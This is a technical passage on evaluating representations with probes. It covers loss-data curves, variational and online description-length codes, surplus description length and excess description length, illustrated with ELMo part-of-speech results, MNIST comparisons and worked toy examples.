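|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS | 1,536 | 77.3 | 62.9 | 49.6 |
| MUGS | 384 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 57.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 1,280 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 63.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 1,024 | 84.3 | 76.5 | 65.5 |

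The smaller MUGS representation scores 0.3 points lower than the larger one with all the labels, but 8.3 points higher with three per class. One way to make a larger representation is to join the outputs of several layers. The result contains the smaller representation, so it encodes at least as much about every label, but a probe may still do worse on it when labels are scarce.

In principle, good regularisation can remove this disadvantage. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, in a simplified regression setting, adding dimensions never raises the expected error if the regularisation is optimal. But finding the optimal regularisation requires labels. With three labels and hundreds of activations, nearly every setting fits the training labels perfectly, so tuning on them is close to arbitrary. The probes in the table did worse with more dimensions even though they were well tuned.

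Using fewer inputs doesn't always help. Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They selected the 16 or 128 numbers that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on those. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary probes did not meaningfully improve average performance for any number of labels tested. One difficulty is that the selection also depends on the scarce labels.

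Principal component analysis avoids that difficulty because it needs no labels. It keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, and researchers can use it to reduce every representation to the same number of dimensions. But it may discard a direction that encodes the label if the activations vary little along it.

The opposite test is to add random noise dimensions to the smaller representation until the sizes match. Independent noise doesn't change the encoded information, or the information linear probes can use, since they can give the noise zero weight. Any drop in the few-label score must therefore come from the probe's difficulty with the extra dimensions. Researchers could pad fastText vectors to 768 dimensions, with noise on the same scale as BERT's activations, and repeat the dependency experiment. If the padded vectors also gave negative values at small budgets, BERT's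 poor results there would be weak evidence that BERT arranges the information badly.

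## Measuring the effort of extraction in bits

A loss-data curve gives a separate loss for each number of labels, so two curves can cross, and which one is lower then depends on the number of labels. Description length sums the losses along the curve into one number.

### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose Alice has a set of representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is the description length.

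If Alice and Bob already share a probe q, she can give short code words to labels that the probe makes likely and long ones to the rest. A label with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. All n labels together take

L_q = Σ log₂ 1/q(yᵢ|rᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. This is the probe's log loss added up over the examples. Without a probe, Alice can treat all K possible labels as equally likely and spend log₂ K bits on each, which is the uniform code. As Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out, knowing R can't save more than I(Y;R) bits per label on average, whatever the code.

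But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, and he can't train one without labels. Alice could send him every weight as a 32-bit number, but this would use far more bits than it saves. A probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's 1,024 activations has about 2.1 million weights, which would take 66 million bits. The uniform code for the 950,028 part-of-speech labels in Hewitt and Liang's training sentences takes only about 5 million.

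### The variational code

Alice can save bits by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. In the variational code, she and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Alice then fits a distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need more precision and wide for the others. She draws the weights θ from β and sends them with a code based on α, which takes log₂ 1/α(θ) bits.

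She gets some of these bits back. Because many draws from β would serve equally well, Alice can let the bits of some other message decide which one she sends. Bob can reconstruct those bits once he has the weights and the labels, so she has sent log₂ 1/β(θ) useful bits for free. (The precision to which she rounds the weights cancels out.) The average net cost of the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, and the whole code takes

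L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_β[Σ log₂ 1/q_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ)].

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight that the probe doesn't need can keep the prior as its distribution, which takes no bits to encode.

To compute the code, researchers:

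1. choose a probe family and a prior;
2. replace each weight with a distribution, usually described by a mean and a standard deviation;
3. adjust these by gradient descent to minimise L_var on all the labels;
4. report the total and its two parts, the cost of the weights and the cost of the labels.

The prior is awkward to choose. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls it "seemingly arbitrary" and describes adaptive priors, which have their own parameters.

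### The online code

Alice can also avoid sending the weights. In the online code, she and Bob agree on an architecture, a training algorithm and a random seed. She sends a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block, and because their setups are identical, they get the same probe. Alice uses it to send the next block, they train again on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent.

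Researchers can compute the length without sending anything:

1. Put the examples in random order and divide them into blocks that grow in size.
2. Count log₂ K bits for each label in the first block.
3. Train a probe on all the blocks so far, and add up its log loss on the next block.
4. Repeat until the last block, and add the block totals together.

If block boundaries fall after t₁, t₂, …, t_S labels, and qₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ labels, the length is

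L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ 1/qₛ(yᵢ|rᵢ),

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and i runs over the labels from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁.

This example uses 1,000 labels, each with two possible values. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, and the remaining blocks contain 100, 200 and 600 labels. The table gives invented losses for two representations.

| Labels in block | A: loss per label | A: bits | B: loss per label | B: bits |
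|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **230** | | **370** |

Both probes end with a loss of 0.1 bits, so the final loss alone does not distinguish the two representations. The code for B is 140 bits longer because its probe learned almost nothing from the first 100 labels and still had a higher loss than the other probe after 200.

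The total also depends on how the labels are divided into blocks. If the second and third blocks were combined into one block of 300, the probe trained on 100 labels would have to predict all 300. With the same losses per label as before, the total would be 250 bits for A and 430 for B. Comparisons between representations should therefore use the same block boundaries. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) also recommends using the same order of examples or averaging over several orders.

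A large probe can overfit the early blocks so badly that it does worse than the uniform code. Blier and Ollivier saw this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's loss on new labels was below the uniform code's after 1,000 images, but its total loss over all labels so far stayed above the uniform code's until 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting the code switch between models, or between copies of one model trained for different lengths of time.

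### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, computed both codes for ELMo on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and on its control. The control gives each word a random but fixed tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the online code, they placed boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling up to 100% of the labels. The table gives accuracy in percent and code lengths in kbits (thousands of bits).

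| Layer | Tags | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags take more bits to learn, and their online code is 75% longer. Layer 0 gives each word a vector that ignores its context. That vector is enough to determine the word's random tag but not always its real one, which limits the accuracy a probe can reach on the real tags.

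Voita and Titov say that description length is correct here and accuracy is not. That judgment seems too harsh, because a probe trained on all the labels does predict the random tags better from layer 0. Description length also measures the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

Part of the codelength for the random tags also doesn't depend on ELMo. The tags follow no pattern, so any code has to convey one for every distinct word. With 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits per tag, that would take 160 kbits for any representation. The increase from 302 kbits at layer 0 to 717 kbits at layer 2 is more informative. Because the labels are the same at both layers, it shows that word identity is harder to extract at layer 2.

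The variational code also reflects this effort in the size of the probe. Voita and Titov used a version that removes units the probe doesn't need. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two 1,000-unit hidden layers, and the table shows how many inputs and hidden units remained.

| Layer | Real tags: inputs, first and second hidden layer | Random tags: inputs, first and second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
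| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

At layer 1, the probe for real tags keeps about 40,000 connections, including those to the 45 outputs, and the probe for random tags keeps about 307,000. Here training itself produces the small probe, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to try out smaller probes by hand to find one that tagged well without memorising easily.

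Voita and Titov repeated the measurements with ten probe settings, using one or two hidden layers with 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units in each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight settings and higher on the real tags in the two with 50 units. The codes for the random tags were longer in all ten settings. The online code length for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kbits at layer 1 and between 107 and 116 kbits at layer 2, but for random tags it ranged from 477 to 790 kbits at layer 1. The ordering of tasks and layers is therefore stable across settings, but the number of bits isn't always, so a published length means little without the probe's settings.

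They also trained the main probe with five random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the layers' code lengths still differed by a wide margin.

Voita and Titov decided when to stop training an ordinary probe by its loss on a separate set of 40,117 labels. Bob would need those labels too, but the online code lengths leave out the bits needed to send them, so the early blocks appear to take fewer bits than they should. The first probe had only 950 labels to train on, so the separate set may have helped it a lot. Because every layer had the same help, this probably didn't change their order.

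### Trained and random encoders

Zhang and Bowman had to cut the labels to 1% before a trained network clearly outperformed an untrained one. Voita and Titov asked whether code lengths would show the difference with all the labels. They compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0, on seven tasks with 6,851 to 2.07 million training labels. The labels were part of speech, phrase type, the grammatical relation between two words, named entity type, the role of a phrase in an event, whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and the semantic relation between two nouns. The table gives results for layer 1, with code lengths in kbits.

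| Task | Accuracy: trained / random | Variational code: trained / random | Online code: trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Named entity | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 |
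| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Semantic relation | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 |

Both codes are shorter for the trained encoder on every task. For part of speech, the random encoder is only 2.1 points less accurate, but its online code is 53% longer. This contrast is partly due to scale, since the error rate also nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%.

Voita and Titov also report that even random layers, because they mix in some context, give shorter codes than layer 0 with both coding methods. In their results, coreference is an exception with the online code, which takes 60 kbits on layer 0 and 65 on the random layers. Learning to use the extra context apparently adds more bits than the context saves.

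### Do few labels and a small probe reflect one property?

Voita and Titov argue that the two codes estimate the same quantity and agree in practice. They conclude that needing few labels and needing only a small probe reflect the same property, the "strength of the regularity in the data".

In an ideal case this is true. Suppose that Bob predicts each label by averaging over all possible weights, starting from the prior α and updating it by Bayes' rule after every label. By the chain rule of probability, the product of his predictions is the probability of the whole sequence:

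q(y₁) · q(y₂|y₁) · … · q(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) = q(y₁, …, yₙ),

where every term also depends on the representations. If Alice sends one label at a time, the online code takes log₂ 1/q(y₁, …, yₙ) bits. The variational code with the same prior exceeds this by the divergence between β and Bob's final beliefs about the weights, so the two lengths are equal if β matches those beliefs exactly.

The parity label from the first worked example shows how this happens. If all subsets of the 20 positions are equally likely, Alice can send the subset in 20 bits, and Bob can then compute every label. She can also send the labels one by one. Each label whose input isn't a sum of earlier inputs takes 1 bit, because the remaining subsets are evenly split over it, and every other label needs no bits. Bob knows the subset after 20 independent examples, so sending the labels also takes 20 bits in total.

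If Bob now trains by gradient descent and never does better than guessing, the online code takes about 1,000 bits to send 1,000 labels, even though the subset still takes only 20 bits to describe. This learner can't find the short rule with any number of labels. The variational code would probably miss it too, since researchers also fit that code by gradient descent. The two measured codes can therefore agree when both have failed to find the rule.

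The prior can also make the codes differ in length, because a fixed prior, like the nuclear norm, is sensitive to the scale of the activations. If all the activations shrink tenfold, the weight in the earlier example needs a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and encoding it takes 72 bits instead of 3.3. The length of the online code wouldn't change if the learner rescaled its inputs before training.

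Blier and Ollivier found that variational and online codes differed greatly in length in practice. They trained whole networks on images, treating the pixels as the representation. On MNIST, their best variational code took 22.2 kbits and their best online code took 4.1 kbits. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 89.0 and 45.3 kbits. Changing the variance of the prior made little difference, so they suspected that the approximation β or the Bayesian model itself caused the gap. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method caused it, and they used a different one.

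A classical theorem says that the codes should agree for large n, each with a length of

n·H(Y|R) + (d/2)·log₂ n

bits plus a constant, where d is the number of parameters. It needs strong assumptions, including that the data come from the model and that each setting of the parameters gives different predictions. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of them. The ELMo probes don't fit the formula either. Even the pruned probe for real tags at layer 1, with its 40,000 connections, would cost about 400 kbits by the second term alone, and the measured codes took 85 and 96 kbits in total. The theorem therefore can't explain why the codes agreed on ELMo.

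The two codes agree partly because both include the errors that remain after training. If a probe does much worse on one representation, both totals rise, even if the codes' measures of the effort of learning are unrelated. A fairer test subtracts those errors before comparing the codes. Voita and Titov did this for the real and random tags, and the effort of learning was much higher for the random tags under both codes, which supports their claim for that comparison.

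It holds up less well for the trained and random encoders, where the pruned probes are almost the same size. For phrase types, the probe on the trained layer 1 kept 1,011 inputs and hidden layers of 53 and 227 units, while the probe on the random layer kept 1,001 inputs and hidden layers of 57 and 235 units. Yet the online code was 90% longer for the random layer than for the trained one, and the variational code was only 45% longer. On all seven tasks, the random encoder did worse relative to the trained one under the online code than under the variational code. Unit counts are a crude measure of size because they don't reflect how precise each weight has to be. Still, a random encoder seems to increase the number of labels a probe needs much more than the probe's final size.

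The variational and online codes also rank some representations differently. On coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random encoder (54.3 kbits against 56.8), but the online code is shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). For named entities and semantic relations, the variational code is shorter at layer 1 and the online code is slightly shorter at layer 2, although Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on every task. Both codes give the same ranking when the differences are large, but researchers should report both when the differences are small. They also shouldn't infer from a short online code that a small probe would be enough.

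### Reading the cost of a probe from the online code

In the invented example, suppose that the probes trained on all 1,000 labels have an average loss of 0.1 bits per label on those same labels. This loss accounts for 100 bits, which leaves 130 bits for learning on A and 270 on B. The online code never sends any weights, so the subtraction above does not by itself show that these remaining bits describe the trained probe.

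Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, under one condition, the difference is on average at least the description length of the trained weights. That length depends on how probable the weights are among all those the same training could produce from the same inputs with other labels. It is a different quantity from KL(β‖α), which compares the weights with a prior chosen in advance.

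The condition is that the trained model gives the true labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew only the inputs, the trained weights and how the training works. It fails if the model underfits and so gives the true labels a low probability. It also fails under strong memorisation, when the weights nearly identify the labels. A probe that has memorised thousands of random tags may fail it in this way, so the theorem doesn't clearly cover the control tasks. Yang and colleagues can't check the condition directly. Of 99 image networks they trained on CIFAR-100, three that fitted their training labels badly had negative differences, which can't be lengths.

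Finzi and colleagues compared the same subtraction with an explicit code for a model. A student model learns from examples that a teacher model generates, and the code contains only what the student needs to reproduce those examples. The subtraction usually gave a result several times larger. The two results correlated well across their datasets, but the researchers warn that this correlation isn't guaranteed. They recommend the subtraction for rough estimates and rankings, partly because the explicit code is 2 to 10 times slower to compute.

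### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to measure how language models encode gender, on the grounds that ordinary probe results depend too much on the probe's settings. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a time-series model. To save time, it keeps training the same probe on new batches mixed with older examples instead of retraining from scratch for each block. This changes the training algorithm, so the code lengths aren't comparable with those from retrained probes.

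Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, the one in the Chronos study draws labels uniformly at random and doesn't tie them to words. Blier and Ollivier proved that no code can shorten such labels by more than a few bits, except with tiny probability. If the control code were much shorter than the uniform code, the procedure would have to contain a mistake, such as labels leaking into the training data early. The control is useful for catching such mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorises.

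*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) applies online code length to highlight explanations instead of activations. These explanations score each word of a prompt by how much it influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned, for example by placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. A probe received only the five highest scores in the passage and had to predict whether the model had answered from the passage or from memory. A shorter online code per answer meant a more informative explanation.

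Sun and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between scores and answers, but considered that estimate prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends. By the mutual information estimate, scores from replacing one word at a time removed about 20% of the uncertainty about where the answer came from, while scores from two widely used methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, removed only about 9%.

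Donoway and colleagues study fine-tuning, which trains the whole model and not just a probe. They want to tell whether it brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. They subtract n times the final model's loss on test data from the online code length, and call the result excess description length. Using test data keeps memorised training labels from counting as learning, and they derive an expected value of zero for random labels. They develop the idea in toy models and leave the experiments to a companion paper. They also warn that, for language models generally, the early bits may only reflect the model learning the required answer format, so they recommend scoring just the answer itself.

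Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use online coding to estimate the code lengths of competing rules. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use either its shape or a colour that often matched the answer. The networks relied on the feature whose rule gave the shortest total code, and this feature changed with the size of the training set.

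## Setting a target loss and measuring the cost of reaching it

Description length still depends on how many labels the researcher collected. In the parity example, sending the labels takes about 20 bits in total given representation A (the raw bits) and an average of at least 0.47 bits per label given B (the noisy copy). B looks better with 30 labels, when the online code takes about 16 bits for B and 20 for A, but worse with 40, when it takes about 21 bits for B and still 20 for A.

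Whitney and colleagues make this objection to accuracy, held-out loss and description length. They add that these measures always rank the representations, even when there are too few labels to train a useful probe on any of them. They propose deciding in advance how good the probe has to be, then measuring what it takes to reach that level.

### Counting labels and counting bits

Let L(i) be the expected held-out log loss of a probe trained on i labels, and let ε be the target loss. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that reaches the target:

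N(ε) = min {n : L(n) ≤ ε}.

The surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

S(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where i runs over 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. (Whitney and colleagues start at i = 1, which leaves out the label that Alice sends before any training.) On a loss-data curve, N(ε) is where the curve meets a horizontal line at height ε, and S(ε) is the area between the curve and that line. It is also the number of extra bits that Alice spends because she and Bob have to learn a probe with loss ε instead of having one from the start.

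If the curve never rises, S(ε) equals the integral of N over all targets from ε upwards. The surplus therefore also depends on how many labels every easier target needs, so two representations that reach ε after the same number of labels can have very different surpluses.

Researchers can get both figures from one set of probes:

1. Choose ε, the probe family and the training algorithm.
2. Train probes at label budgets that grow by a constant factor, with several draws at each, and average the test losses.
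3. Record the smallest budget at which the average loss is no higher than ε.
4. For each interval between budgets, take the loss at the left end, subtract ε, and multiply any positive difference by the number of labels in the interval. Add up the results.

The invented example from the previous section had losses of 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits on A after 0, 100, 200 and 400 labels, and 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on B. With a target of 0.25 bits, the surpluses are

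A: 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.05 = 80 bits,
B: 100 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.65 + 200 × 0.35 = 210 bits.

The probe reaches the target loss with 200 labels on A and 400 on B. Training more probes with label counts between the last one that missed the target and the first one that reached it would make these numbers more precise.

### When only a lower bound is available

Neither probe in the example reaches a target of 0.05 bits. The sums over all 1,000 labels, 180 and 320 bits, are lower bounds because labels after the thousandth would add more. The sample complexity is more than 400 in both cases, since that was the size of the largest training set. Neither pair of bounds is enough to show which representation is better for this target, because the curve for A might level off at 0.08 bits while the curve for B keeps falling.

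Even the lower bound depends on the choice of budgets. The loss is normally highest at the left end of an interval, so wide intervals give a larger sum than retraining after every label would. The bound applies to a code that retrains only at the chosen budgets.

Sampling error matters most when a curve runs close to the target. The algorithm in Whitney and colleagues' appendix marks an estimate as tight only if the measured loss has fallen to ε/2, but they use the looser rule in step 3 for their experiments. They also prove an error bound for losses between 0 and 1, but it is too weak to help in practice. With eight draws and up to 1,000 labels, it allows an error of 814 in a sum that can't exceed 1,000. The bound assumes one test example per draw, whereas researchers normally average over a whole test set and get far more precise estimates.

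### Choosing the target

No probe can reach a target below H(Y|R), so for such a target both costs are infinite. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw inputs with all the available labels and using its validation loss as ε. In an application, the target should come from the design. If an object detector only has to be right on 80% of video frames, the best representation is the one that gets there with the fewest labels. (Sample complexity works with accuracy as well as log loss, but a surplus in bits needs log loss.)

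Whitney and colleagues say that the benchmark rule keeps the surplus bounded for any representation at least as good as the raw data. The bound also requires a probe that can reach the target. For example, a large model might learn parity perfectly from the raw bits, while a logistic probe on the same bits never gets below 1 bit of loss. The logistic probe's surplus is infinite for any target below 1 bit, which is correct for that probe family.

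The choice of target can also reverse a ranking. The table gives both costs for the parity example. As before, the probe on A solves for the subset, and the probe on B estimates how often the bit matches the label.

| Target | A: labels | A: surplus | B: labels | B: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 bits | 20 | about 7 bits | 4 | about 0.6 bits |
| 0.1 bits | 23 | about 18 bits | never reached | infinite |

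This method still requires choosing a target loss, but a target loss is easier to defend than a label budget. However many labels the evaluation used, B is the right choice for someone who can tolerate a loss of 0.6 bits, but it can't meet a target of 0.1 bits.

### Handwritten digits

Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and an eight-number code from a variational autoencoder trained without labels to compress and reconstruct the digits. The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the target loss was 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits. The table gives losses, description lengths and surpluses in nats.

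| Labels | Measure | Autoencoder | CIFAR features | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| 60 | Description length | 94 | 123 | 147 |
| 60 | Surplus | > 88 | > 117 | > 141 |
| 60 | Labels to reach target | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 31,936 | Description length | 4,898 | 2,165 | 5,002 |
| 31,936 | Surplus | > 1,705 | 261 | 1,837 |
| 31,936 | Labels to reach target | > 31,936 | 3,395 | 31,936 |

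With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest description length, but its loss is still seven times the target. The CIFAR features reach the target by 3,395 labels and are best on every measure with 31,936. The autoencoder may do better with few labels partly because its representation has only eight dimensions, while the other two have 784 each.

By the end, the autoencoder has the highest loss of the three, but its description length is still slightly shorter than the pixels' because that total includes the early labels, on which its loss was lower. The surplus can't yet separate the two, since it is 1,837 nats for the pixels and at least 1,705 for the autoencoder. Sample complexity does separate them, but only narrowly, because the pixels reached the target at the largest budget in the table. Under the appendix's stricter rule, the pixels' surplus would also be only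 a lower bound.

### Parts of speech in ELMo

Whitney and colleagues also used Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task, with the same probe and a target loss of 0.1 nats. All figures except the label counts are in nats.

| Labels | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 461 | Surplus | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
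| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| 474,838 | Surplus | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Labels to reach target | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, layer 0, the layer without context, has the shortest description length, but layer 1 has the lowest loss by a hundredth of a nat. With 474,838 examples, layer 1 has the shortest description length, and layer 0 still hasn't reached the target loss.

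The upper layers also differ more in surplus than in description length. Layer 2's description length is 24% longer than layer 1's, while its surplus is 2.6 times as large. The surplus excludes the roughly 0.1 nats that each label still takes once the probe has learned the task, which make up most of the description length.

The reported surpluses may not be exact. Layer 0's loss stays above the target throughout, so its surplus should be its description length minus 0.1 × 474,838, or about 44,900 nats. Whitney and colleagues report 40,883 and don't explain the difference. The surpluses for layers 1 and 2 are far enough apart that their order is probably right.

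### Is the surplus finite?

Whitney and colleagues present the surplus as an improvement on description length because the surplus is bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that the surplus grows without limit as labels accumulate, and they prefer Bayesian mutual information partly for that reason. The two papers disagree because whether the surplus is bounded depends on the target loss.

Suppose the loss never rises as the number of labels grows, and approaches a limit L∞. If ε is above L∞, the loss drops to ε after some finite number of labels, every later term of the sum is zero, and the surplus is finite. This case covers the ELMo and MNIST experiments in which the probe reached the target.

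Whitney and colleagues also give an earlier definition, the one Pimentel and Cotterell discuss, which subtracts the true conditional entropy instead of a tolerance. If the probe's loss can approach this entropy, the target is exactly L∞, and the terms of the sum may never reach zero. The sum is then finite only if the terms shrink fast enough.

For a smooth probe with d parameters, they don't. Let θ* be the best parameters and θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate from n labels. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the parameters raises it by about

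½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*),

where J is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. If the family contains the true probabilities, the covariance of the error is about J⁻¹/n. Averaging the expression above then gives

½ · trace(J J⁻¹)/n = d/(2n) nats.

The excess loss shrinks like 1/n, so its sum, (d/2)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), is close to (d/2) ln n and grows without limit. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) cites many analyses of online codes that found the same growth, up to a bounded term.

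Pimentel and Cotterell reach the same result differently, by showing that the surplus over the true entropy is the information a Bayesian agent gains from the labels about its own parameters. A continuous parameter has infinitely many digits, so there is always more to learn about it. The error in estimating it shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so a hundredfold increase in labels fixes about one more decimal digit of each parameter. For a logistic probe on 768 activations, which has 769 parameters, doubling the number of labels adds about 385 bits to the surplus.

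Their argument holds only for continuous parameters. The parity example has only 2²⁰ possible subsets, and beyond 20 labels each new label roughly halves the expected loss. The surplus above the exact limit of zero is therefore finite, at 20 bits.

The growth rate (d/2) ln n doesn't apply to every probe. When a one-parameter family doesn't contain the true distribution, *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* finds that growth is still logarithmic, but multiplied by the ratio of the data's actual variance to the variance predicted by the model. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) studies a related quantity, the information that a time series' past carries about its future. This information grows logarithmically when there are finitely many parameters to learn, but can grow as a power of the series' length when the model is a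 function with no fixed number of parameters. In probes with hidden layers, many settings of the weights give the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that description length in such models depends on this degeneracy, whereas the classical theory uses curvature.

Even a finite surplus can depend heavily on how close the target is to the limit. By the 1/n rule, the logistic probe needs about 7,700 labels to come within 0.05 nats of its limit and about 38,000 to come within 0.01. The tighter target adds about 620 nats to the surplus. A surplus is therefore hard to interpret without its ε, just as a description length is without its n.

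### Subtracting the loss actually achieved

A researcher with a few hundred labels may have no suitable target, or no hope of reaching one. The excess description length that Donoway and colleagues proposed avoids this problem by subtracting the final test loss:

excess description length = online code length − n · L_test.

Suppose the final probes in the invented example both have a test loss of 0.08 bits per label, or 80 bits for 1,000 labels. The online codes took 230 bits for A and 370 for B, so the excess is 150 and 290 bits.

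If L* is the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters allows, then

excess = (code length − n · L*) − n · (L_test − L*).

The term in the first bracket is the surplus so far, measured from the best possible loss, and the excess can't be larger than this surplus. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference between the two per example vanishes as n grows. They state that the two converge, but the total difference needn't vanish. For the smooth probe above, L_test − L* is about d/(2n), so the excess stays about d/2 nats below the surplus however many labels there are.

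Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess isn't negative if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting breaks this condition. If a probe's predictions have an average loss of 0.9 bits per label over 100 labels, and too many further passes over the data leave it with a test loss of 1.1 bits per label, the excess is −20 bits.

The expected excess per example is the average loss during the first pass over the labels minus the final loss, so it depends on the training algorithm. If the learning rate is too low, early predictions improve slowly, and the excess can rise even if the model ends up equally good. The excess also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation that grows like √n, so Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting the variation alongside the estimate.

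The excess is defined without a target loss, so Whitney and colleagues' objection applies again. On representation A in the parity example, the excess is about 0.01 bits with 10 labels and 20 bits with 30 labels. It is small with 10 labels because the probe has learned almost nothing that helps on new inputs, not because parity is easy to learn from A. A probe that never learns anything has an excess of zero. Comparisons between representations therefore need to report the test loss and the number of labels alongside the excess.

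### Toy models of learning

Donoway and colleagues use small models to show what the excess counts. In one of them, a task consists of K separate concepts, and the learner masters a concept as soon as it has seen one example. Each example comes from a random concept, and mastering its concept lowers the loss on it by Δ bits. After n examples the learner has missed a given concept with probability about e^(−n/K), and the expected excess works out at

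KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 4 bits, this gives:

| Examples | Excess (bits) | Excess per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 106 | 1.06 |
| 179 | 214 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |

The first ten examples teach the learner at most ten concepts. It still fails on the other 90 or more, so the final loss is high and the excess is small. The excess per example peaks at about 1.79K examples, where K is the number of concepts. By then the learner has seen 83% of the concepts, and the excess per example falls afterward because new examples mostly repeat old ones.

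Another model concerns rules that rarely apply. A rule that reduces the loss by 1 bit on 2% of inputs lowers the expected test loss by only 0.02 bits.

A third model describes how much a learner can learn from a single label. The learner considers m rules equally likely, and only one of them fits the example it sees. Donoway and colleagues say that this example adds log₂ k bits to the excess, where k is the number of possible labels, while removing log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. But they also assume that every label fits equally many rules, which is compatible with only one rule fitting the example only if k = m. Without that assumption, if one rule in eight predicts the observed label, the learner gave that label a probability of 1/8, so it takes 3 bits to encode, even if only two labels are possible. Such labels are rare enough that the learner never gains more than 1 bit on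 average from a label with two possible values.

The expected excess is zero when each example's label is drawn separately at random. It is positive in Hewitt and Liang's control task, where each word has a random tag that stays the same in the test sentences, so a probe can lower its test loss by memorising the tags.

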